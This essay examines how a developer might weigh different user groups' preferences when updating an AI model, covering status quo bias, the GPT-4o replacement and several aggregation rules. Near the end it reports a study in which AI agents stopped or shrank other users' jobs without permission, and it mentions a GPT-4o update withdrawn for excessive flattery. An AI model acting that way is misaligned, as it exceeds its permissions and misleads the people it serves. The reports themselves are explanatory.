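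Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, which accounts for the drawbacks of change itself. To adapt it to caution, suppose users start phrasing their requests differently, and the model's caution drops from 5 to 4. The developer retrains it back to 5. A year later, users return to their old phrasing, which raises the level to 6 without further training. If nobody then wants to pay for retraining to lower it, people who originally objected to 6 were probably objecting to the change rather than the level.

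The default also depends on what the developer treats as unchanged. At the beginning of this story, A can veto an update that would raise caution to 6. At the end, caution is at 6 because the developer has left the model's parameters alone, and B can veto an update that would lower it. The groups want the same things throughout, but the rule protects a different level of caution.

### If the rival model had come first

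A simpler check is to swap the order of the two models and see whether the rule would have kept the rival if it had come first. This swap test extends Munger and Vanberg's example with the five voters. With a gentle model at (5, 2) and a blunter one at (5, 5), the rule keeps whichever the developer built first. If the gentle model comes first, A and B veto the blunter one, which is 1.24 farther from each of their ideals. If the blunter model comes first, C vetoes the gentle one, which is 3 farther from C's ideal.

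Which of two models comes first makes no difference if one is better for some groups and worse for none. The developer will keep the better model if it comes first and accept it if it comes second. The rule is therefore biased towards the current model only when the groups' interests conflict.

People's own ratings may add to this bias. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The researchers offered each customer six combinations of reliability and price:

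| Customers' existing service | Chose the service they had | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| High reliability | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Low reliability | 58.3% | 5.8% |

If a utility had applied the Pareto rule to these preferences, each group would have blocked a switch to the other's service. Some customers may have had good reasons to keep the service they had, such as having already bought a generator. The results of one experiment are harder to explain this way. Researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then let them swap. About half should have received the gift they liked less, yet around 90% kept what they had.

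A developer can reduce this effect by asking raters to compare answers without telling them which model is the current one. The ratings then reflect what raters think of the answers, though raters may still favour the current model because they are used to its style.

Failing the swap test shows that defenders of the current model need a reason why coming first matters, but it doesn't prove that keeping the model is irrational.

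### What people lose when a model is replaced

There are good reasons of this kind. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmer manner. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that paying subscribers could continue to use the old model. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. On 10 August, he wrote that it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work.

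An average of users' scores could easily have hidden this loss. When OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people.

Unlabelled comparisons could have hidden the loss too. Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* opens with a similar case from 1985, when Coca-Cola replaced its classic formula with a sweeter drink. Tasters had preferred the new drink when they didn't know which was which, but customers complained so much that the company brought back the old one within three months. A blind test removes the bias in favour of a familiar product, but also any reasonable attachment to it. Nebel argues that preferring the familiar product can be fully rational. If rationality depends only on what a person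 cares about, it isn't irrational to care about what one already has.

People also make plans around stable behaviour. Munger and Vanberg cite the US Supreme Court's decision in 1992 to preserve a constitutional right to abortion, partly because a generation had grown up relying on it. The Court abolished the right in 2022, so reliance can be a strong reason without being decisive. Reliance on a model is usually less serious, but a business that has tested its software with one model can't predict what will break when it switches to the next.

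Changing models takes effort as well. Suppose a new model saves a user an hour a month, but learning to work with it takes ten hours. The user recovers that time after ten months. If the developer replaces the model every six months, the user loses four hours each time, even though every new model is better than the last. Bostrom and Ord warn that people tend to exaggerate such one-time burdens, while the benefits of a good change are permanent. But the benefits are permanent only if the change lasts. The effort of switching is a reason to update less often, and perhaps to test satisfaction after users have had time to adjust, but not to let one group block an update forever.

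Losses may also matter more than gains of the same size. But the same outcome can be a loss or a missed gain, depending on how someone describes it. Bostrom and Ord recount an experiment about a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 lives for certain, 72% of people chose it over a gamble. When the same result was described as 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. Even if losses deserve extra weight, a veto gives them far too much. If an update gives nine groups 1 point each and takes 1 point from a tenth, the loss would have to count more than nine times as much as a gain to justify blocking the update.

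The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) gives a different reason for preferring what exists. In *Rescuing conservatism*, he defends a bias towards keeping a valuable thing even when something more valuable could replace it. We may value it as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. A parent might refuse to exchange a child's clumsy drawing for a much better one by a stranger. Cohen also thinks we should accept some things as given and not try to control everything.

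This view fits the users who felt attached to GPT-4o, but it doesn't support a general veto. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the bias as non-absolute, so a large enough improvement can outweigh it. The bias also covers only what is valuable, so Cohen's reasons don't apply to a model's inaccurate answers about a small country, however long it has been giving them. And unlike a burned painting, a replaced model can still exist. Keeping a copy available to those who want it would preserve what they value without making it the default for everybody.

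In August 2025, OpenAI let people who preferred the old model go back to it, while everyone else could use the new one. Running two models costs more, and some behaviour shouldn't be kept in either. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. Some users may have liked the flattery, but that doesn't mean it was good for them.

### Does any of this protect a model nobody has used?

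These reasons are much weaker for an initial model that the developer has never released. No one has planned around it, learned how it behaves or grown attached to it. If the developer has built two candidate models and a group prefers one, choosing the other takes nothing away from that group, and it looks like a loss only if the preferred model happened to come first.

Cohen's argument doesn't help much here either. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that many of Cohen's examples could be explained by properties such as historical significance, which an unreleased model doesn't yet have. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, prefers an explanation based on how our choices affect the valuable object itself. That could in principle apply to an unreleased model, but training normally starts from a copy of the parameters, so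 the developer can change a model's behaviour and still keep the original.

Risk is a somewhat better reason to treat the current model as the default. After millions of conversations, a developer knows a good deal about how a released model can fail, which is a reason to demand strong evidence before changing it. If the model is unreleased, the developer knows only what its tests have found. If it has tested the initial model and an updated version equally well, this argument favours neither. If it has tested the initial model more thoroughly, it can test the updated version just as thoroughly before releasing either.

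The stakeholder groups did not agree to the initial model's behaviour, which comes from its training data and the developer's choices. Even a real agreement might not bind people who had no part in it. William Godwin asked in the 1790s why a contract his father made before he was born should bind him, and Rae repeats the question.

Buchanan's own standard can be used against some initial models. Vanberg explains that Buchanan asked whether the rules people live under could have come from a unanimous agreement. If members of the three groups had to choose a model before knowing which group they would belong to, they would have good reason to choose (5, 4), and it is hard to see why they would all choose A's ideal, (2, 2). At (2, 2), they would be 4.24 from their own ideal on average and 6.71 in the worst case. At (5, 4), the average is 3.74 and the worst case is 4. The case against a model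 at (5, 3) is weaker, since the average there is 3.77 and the worst case is 5, and people might reasonably disagree about such small differences. Vanberg cautions that only an actual decision could show what people would agree on.

Minorities still need protection in a new model, but the initial model is a poor measure of what they are owed. Suppose people already use a model at (5, 4), and the developer is training a successor that starts at (9, 9). From there, moving the successor to (7, 6) is a Pareto improvement. But if the developer then replaces the released model with it, A's users end up 2.80 farther from their ideal than they are now, and B's end up 0.52 farther. Every step would have satisfied the rule, yet two of the three groups would be worse off than before. A developer who wants to protect what people rely on should therefore compare the successor with the model they already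 use.

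## Which other rules protect minorities, and what do they give up?

Suppose people already use a model at (5, 3), so that it is a fair baseline. The Pareto rule keeps the model there, although C is 5 away from its ideal and A and B are only 3.16 away from theirs. Several other rules would move it towards C at some cost to A and B. The table shows where each rule leads from (5, 3) and how much nearer each group gets to its ideal:

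| Rule | Final model | A and B, each | C | Does the result depend on the initial model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto rule | (5, 3) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Nash bargaining, with the initial model as the fallback | (5, 3) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Smallest total distance | (5, 3.73) | −0.30 | +0.73 | No |
| Tolerance of 0.5, measured from the start | up to (5, 4.10) | −0.50 | +1.10 | Yes |
| Best result for the worst-off group | (5, 4.25) | −0.59 | +1.25 | No |
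| A separate model for each group | each group's ideal | +3.16 | +5.00 | No |

Minimising the total distance helps C here only because the three groups are weighted equally. If A had more than half of the users and the developer weighted each user equally, the total distance would be smallest at A's ideal, which is 6.71 away from C's.

### Helping the worst-off group

Maximin training optimizes a model for the group it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. In their experiment with film reviews, a majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity. Without maximin, a model trained on everyone's pooled choices wrote very positive reviews and ignored brevity. The researchers also prove that a pooled reward model's error for a group has a lower bound proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the feedback.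 Other things being equal, this bound is 1.9 times as high for a group with 5% of the feedback as for a group with half of it.

Their method sorts annotators into groups by their choices and trains a reward model for each. It then looks for the policy with the highest value of

(lowest average reward of any group) − β × (drift from the starting model).

The penalty for drifting from the initial model gives that model some influence, but no group can veto an update. Groups that are already well served have little protection. For example, maximin ranks a model that scores 4, 4 and 3.1 for three groups above one that scores 9, 9 and 3, because its lowest score is higher.

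Small groups may also get less help than the formula implies. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF's answers get worse for a minority as its share of the data shrinks. A likely reason is that the minority's reward model has too few comparisons to learn from.

Maximin has a deeper problem, which is that comparisons alone can't show which group is worst off. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but may turn the worst-off group into the best-off one. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) handles a similar problem for measured values by assuming that each value has the same average score under some known policy. If a developer made the same assumption about groups, with the initial model as the known policy, the worst-off group would be the one that had gained least since the start. Maximin would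 then keep the model at (5, 3), just as the Pareto rule does. It can move the model from there only if the developer has an independent way to compare how well off the groups are.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) shows how much the scale of the scores can matter. In its simulation, an inspector could monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. Each of five agents cared about a different warehouse, and they expressed their losses on different scales. The researchers measured each agent's result by where it fell between that agent's worst and best possible outcomes. Inequality on the Gini index, where 0 means equal results, was 0.44 after maximising total reward and 0.29 after maximising the lowest reward.

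It was only 0.02 when they used ranks instead of scores. Their rank-based rule picks the policy whose lowest ranking by anyone is as high as possible. They prove that there is always a policy that everyone likes at least as much as about 37% of all possible policies. Ranks remove the need for a common scale, but they don't show how strongly anyone feels.

Maximin can reward exaggeration too. If C claims an ideal directness of 10 instead of 8, the maximin point moves from (5, 4.25) to (5, 5.44), which is 1.19 closer to what C really wants. The same claim does not move the point with the smallest total distance.

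### Meeting every group's requirement

Xiong and Singh also consider groups that agree on how helpful or harmless an answer is but disagree about how much each value matters. They calculate a group's overall score from the separate scores r₁, …, rₘ as

(α₁r₁^p + … + αₘrₘ^p)^(1/p), with p no higher than 1.

The weights α show which values the group cares about, and a lower p means the group minds more if any one of them scores badly. Suppose one model scores 9 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, while another scores 6 for both. With equal weights, a group with p = 1 rates them 6.5 and 6 overall and prefers the first, while a group with p = −1 rates them 5.54 and 6 and prefers the second. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score counts, which is maximin applied to values.

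Each group can then set a requirement. If both groups in the example require at least 5.8, only the second model satisfies them both. The training method looks for a policy whose scores satisfy every group, or come as close as possible. If no such policy exists, at least one group falls short. Xiong and Singh also offer a version that minimises a combined measure of the groups' shortfalls.

Whether the initial model matters depends on how the requirements are set. If the developer sets each one at the score that the initial model already achieves, any policy that meets them all leaves nobody worse off, as under the Pareto rule. Requirements based on what people need can leave some groups worse off. For example, if no group may be more than 4 from its ideal, the model can't stay at (5, 3), and the point that meets the requirement with the smallest total distance is (5, 4). This puts A and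 B each 0.44 farther from their ideals, but nobody ends up very badly served.

### Bargaining from a fallback

In 1950, John Nash proposed that bargainers choose the outcome with the largest product of gains, measuring each person's gain from what they would get if the talks failed. Groups can use different scales for their scores, because multiplying one group's scores by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the choice unchanged. But each group's scores must show how much the group gains, not only whether it gains.

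If the fallback is the initial model, Nash bargaining chooses among the models that the Pareto rule would accept, so its result also depends on where training starts. From (5, 0) it leads to (5, 2.37), and from (5, 10) to (5, 7.37). The developer could instead set each group's fallback to the worst model for that group anywhere on the ten-by-ten plane. The result is then (5, 4.45) wherever training starts, but A and B can end up worse off than with the current model. Nash bargaining protects people only from doing worse than the fallback, so the protection it gives depends largely on which fallback the developer chooses.

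### Comparing each group with its own best

A group's result can also be measured against what the group could have had. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) study a single question with a fixed list of answers, where a lottery gives each answer a probability. Each group's benchmark is the permitted lottery that would satisfy its members most on average. The group's distortion is the average satisfaction its benchmark would give divided by the average satisfaction it actually gets. A distortion of 1.25 means the group gets 80% of the satisfaction its benchmark would give.

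The GLHF method maintains a lottery for each group and gives each user a mixture of the lotteries for the groups they belong to. A comparison made by a young rural woman updates the lotteries for young people, rural people and women. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would leave too little data for each one.

With enough data, no group's distortion exceeds

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

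where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If β is 1, a person picks the best possible answer over the worst 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08. If β is 4, they do so 98% of the time, but the limit rises to 2.07, which guarantees a group less than half of its benchmark. More reliable choices lead to a weaker guarantee because they reveal less about how much people care. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this limit in the worst case, although a group whose members share a favourite answer can do much better.

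One test of GLHF used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age and expertise. Training used one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with GLHF, 1.12 with a lottery that gave each coffee an equal chance, and 1.28 with a standard method that learned one lottery for everyone. Compared with the equal lottery, the standard method raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off.

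With the equal lottery as the baseline, the Pareto rule would therefore reject the standard method's result. It would accept GLHF's, which gave every group lower distortion, and so higher average satisfaction, than the equal lottery did. GLHF produced a Pareto improvement, although it wasn't designed to, because it could give different groups different coffees. The experiment is better evidence than the theorem that GLHF can do this. By my calculation, a 95% guarantee at that sample size would still let a rival lottery win by about 0.84 across the whole population, where 1 means winning every time. However, the researchers chose the groups partly for their distinctive tastes, which probably increased the benefit of treating them separately.

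The guarantee doesn't rule out losses, since a group that already gets its benchmark from the current model would lose about 7% if its distortion rose to 1.08. GLHF also requires knowing which groups each user belongs to, both during training and afterwards. Its results depend on a reference lottery too, because it limits how far any answer's probability can move from its probability in that lottery. In the coffee experiment, this limit meant nobody could get their favourite more than about 73% of the time.

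### A veto in proportion to size

The Pareto rule gives every group the same veto, whatever its size. The proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, lets a group block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the population. A group that makes up a share s of the population can block an option if all its members prefer the same set of other options to it, and that set contains more than 1 − s of all the options.

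If 25 out of 100 people agree on which two of ten possible answers are worst, they can block both. They prefer the other eight, which is 80% of the answers, and a group of that size needs more than 75%. A group of 15 needs more than 85%, so it can block only an answer that all its members rank last. The core consists of the answers that no group can block. Any people with similar objections can form a group, even if it isn't on an official list. Their scores don't need a common scale, because only rankings matter.

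Suppose that each group contains a third of the people and that we count possible models by their area on the plane. C can then block any model more than about 5.56 from its ideal, because it prefers over two thirds of the plane to such a model. That rules out A's ideal, (2, 2). It also rules out (5, 2), where the Pareto rule can leave a model that started at (5, 0). A and B can together block C's ideal. On the vertical line through C's ideal, the core contains every model with a directness between about 2.4 and 7.2. The core therefore excludes the most one-sided models wherever training starts, but it includes (5, 3) and doesn't determine which of the remaining models to choose.

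Alamdari and colleagues describe a way to use the core to combine several people's preferred policies. Each of the n people in turn removes the policies they like least, about 1/n of all possible policies. The developer then picks the remaining policy with the highest total reward. This step compares people's scores, but only among the remaining policies.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, apply the core to statements meant to express what a divided group has in common. They simulated 100 voters with a language model, wrote one statement for each, and let each method see only 20 voters and 20 statements. They measured how far a statement was from the core by the smallest extra margin that would stop every coalition from blocking it, so 0 is best. The table gives the averages for abortion:

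| How the statement was chosen | Mixed voters | Conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|
| A veto procedure | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Written by a language model that knew only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Written by a language model that had descriptions of the 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| At random | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The language model did fairly well with a mixed population. With conservative voters, it did worse than a random choice unless it had descriptions of them, even if it saw how they ranked the 20 statements. Among mixed voters, picking the statement with the most first-place votes also did worse than a random choice, at 0.0865. All of these voters were simulated, but Chooi and colleagues found the same order among the voting rules in data from real elections.

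A minority's power to block an option depends on which options count and how much weight each has. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. The minority can block the insults if it makes up more than 1% of the people. But if the model wrote insults 40% of the time, a minority of 10% would prefer only 60% of the model's answers to the insults, and it would need 90% to block them. So if the developer takes the options from the initial model's answers, that model's faults can weaken the minority's protection against those faults.

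### How much should a small group be able to block?

Proportional vetoes can let through an option that most people find unacceptable, if those people don't agree on enough better options. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for decisions about what to allow, such as the limits on an AI system. In its version of the core, people can help block only options they personally find unacceptable.

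Doubling everyone's blocking power would ensure that any surviving option has majority approval, but it would also double the power of very small groups. Dong and colleagues instead divide the size of the blocking group by the number of people who approve of the option. If everyone outside the group approves, the group can block these shares of the options:

| Group size, out of 100 people | Proportional | Doubled | Weighted by approval |
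|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 40 | 40% | 80% | 67% |

The weighted rule keeps a small group's power close to its proportional share unless many others also disapprove. If only 50 people approve, the power of a group of ten rises to 20%.

They compared these rules on 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark any as unacceptable. The proportional rule let through an answer without majority approval in 52 cases. In 50 cases, requiring only majority approval let through an answer that a minority could have blocked under the proportional rule. The weighted rule avoids both failures by design. However, none of these rules helps a very small group when there are so few options. With four answers, even a group's last choice is worse than only 75% of the options, so under the proportional rule a group must include more than a quarter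 of the people to block any answer.

Another way to adjust the balance is to give popular answers more weight. Suppose 60 people rank answer a first and b second, while 40 rank b first, c second and a last. If all three answers count equally, the 40 can block a, because they prefer two thirds of the answers to it and need only 60%. If each answer's weight is its share of first-place votes, b and c together have a weight of 40%, less than the 60% they need, so the 40 can't block a. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) describes a range of rules between these extremes, which weight each answer by how many people rank it among their top k. Raising k protects minorities more but gives majorities less influence.

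Counting only first-place votes can also let an answer survive when everyone prefers another one, because an answer that is nobody's first choice has no weight. Rossi corrects this by adding a tiny weight to every answer, so everyone together can block an answer that is worse for all of them.

### Giving people different answers

All these rules divide losses that arise because everyone gets the same model. If each group could have its own model, A's could move to (2, 2), B's to (8, 2) and C's to (5, 8). No group would be worse off, so even the Pareto rule would accept the change.

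Personalisation can also limit what developers do for their own benefit. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) analyses a market in which every provider has its own aims, such as selling a particular drug, and each user picks the provider that serves them best. The paper's main assumption is that each provider's interests divide into separate parts, one per user, and that what each user wants matches a positively weighted mix of different providers' parts. If providers can treat users separately, every user then does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information all providers share. If one user were badly served, some provider could gain by offering that user something better without changing anything for other users.

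This argument fails when each provider must offer everyone the same model. In one of the paper's examples, the first provider wants user 1 informed but cares twice as much about keeping user 2 uninformed, and the second provider has the same preferences with the users swapped. Each provider gets 1/3 if both users are informed and 2/3 if neither is. Both providers can therefore end up offering a useless model, although both users want the same information.

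Collina and colleagues checked the condition with opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. A mixture of models matched the groups' views better as the number of models grew, but some groups remained harder to match. This supports the condition but doesn't show that real competition would serve everyone well. For that, users would have to notice which provider served them best and be able to switch.

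### Where one decision has to serve everyone

Some decisions can't be personalised because people share the result. If a company uses one model to write its public safety notice, A and C can't each have their own version. The same is true when personal assistants draw on a common budget or calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent acting for a whole group with separate agents for each user. In one test, 4 to 16 simulated researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. Agents running on some other models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times per run.

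These agents had conflicting tasks but had not been trained on different people's values, so much of the damage came from poor coordination. Adding a leader told to maximise total value made teams of four and eight users do better than the single agent. But the leader needed a ranking of everybody's jobs, so someone still had to decide whose needs should come first, even though each user had a loyal agent.

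Personalisation can also harm people outside the conversation. Collina and colleagues assume that a user's outcome depends only on that user's action, so they leave out fraud victims and others harmed by someone else's use of a model. Limits on dangerous help therefore need to be the same for every user, set for example by a fixed safety requirement or a collective decision of the kind Dong and colleagues study. A developer can still personalise tone, length and most warnings within those limits.

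Finally, the developer has to know what each person wants. GLHF relies on group membership, which people may not want to reveal and which predicts an individual's wishes imperfectly. People who use the model for the first time or without an account still get a default version, so the developer has to choose a single point on the plane for them, with the same conflicts as before.
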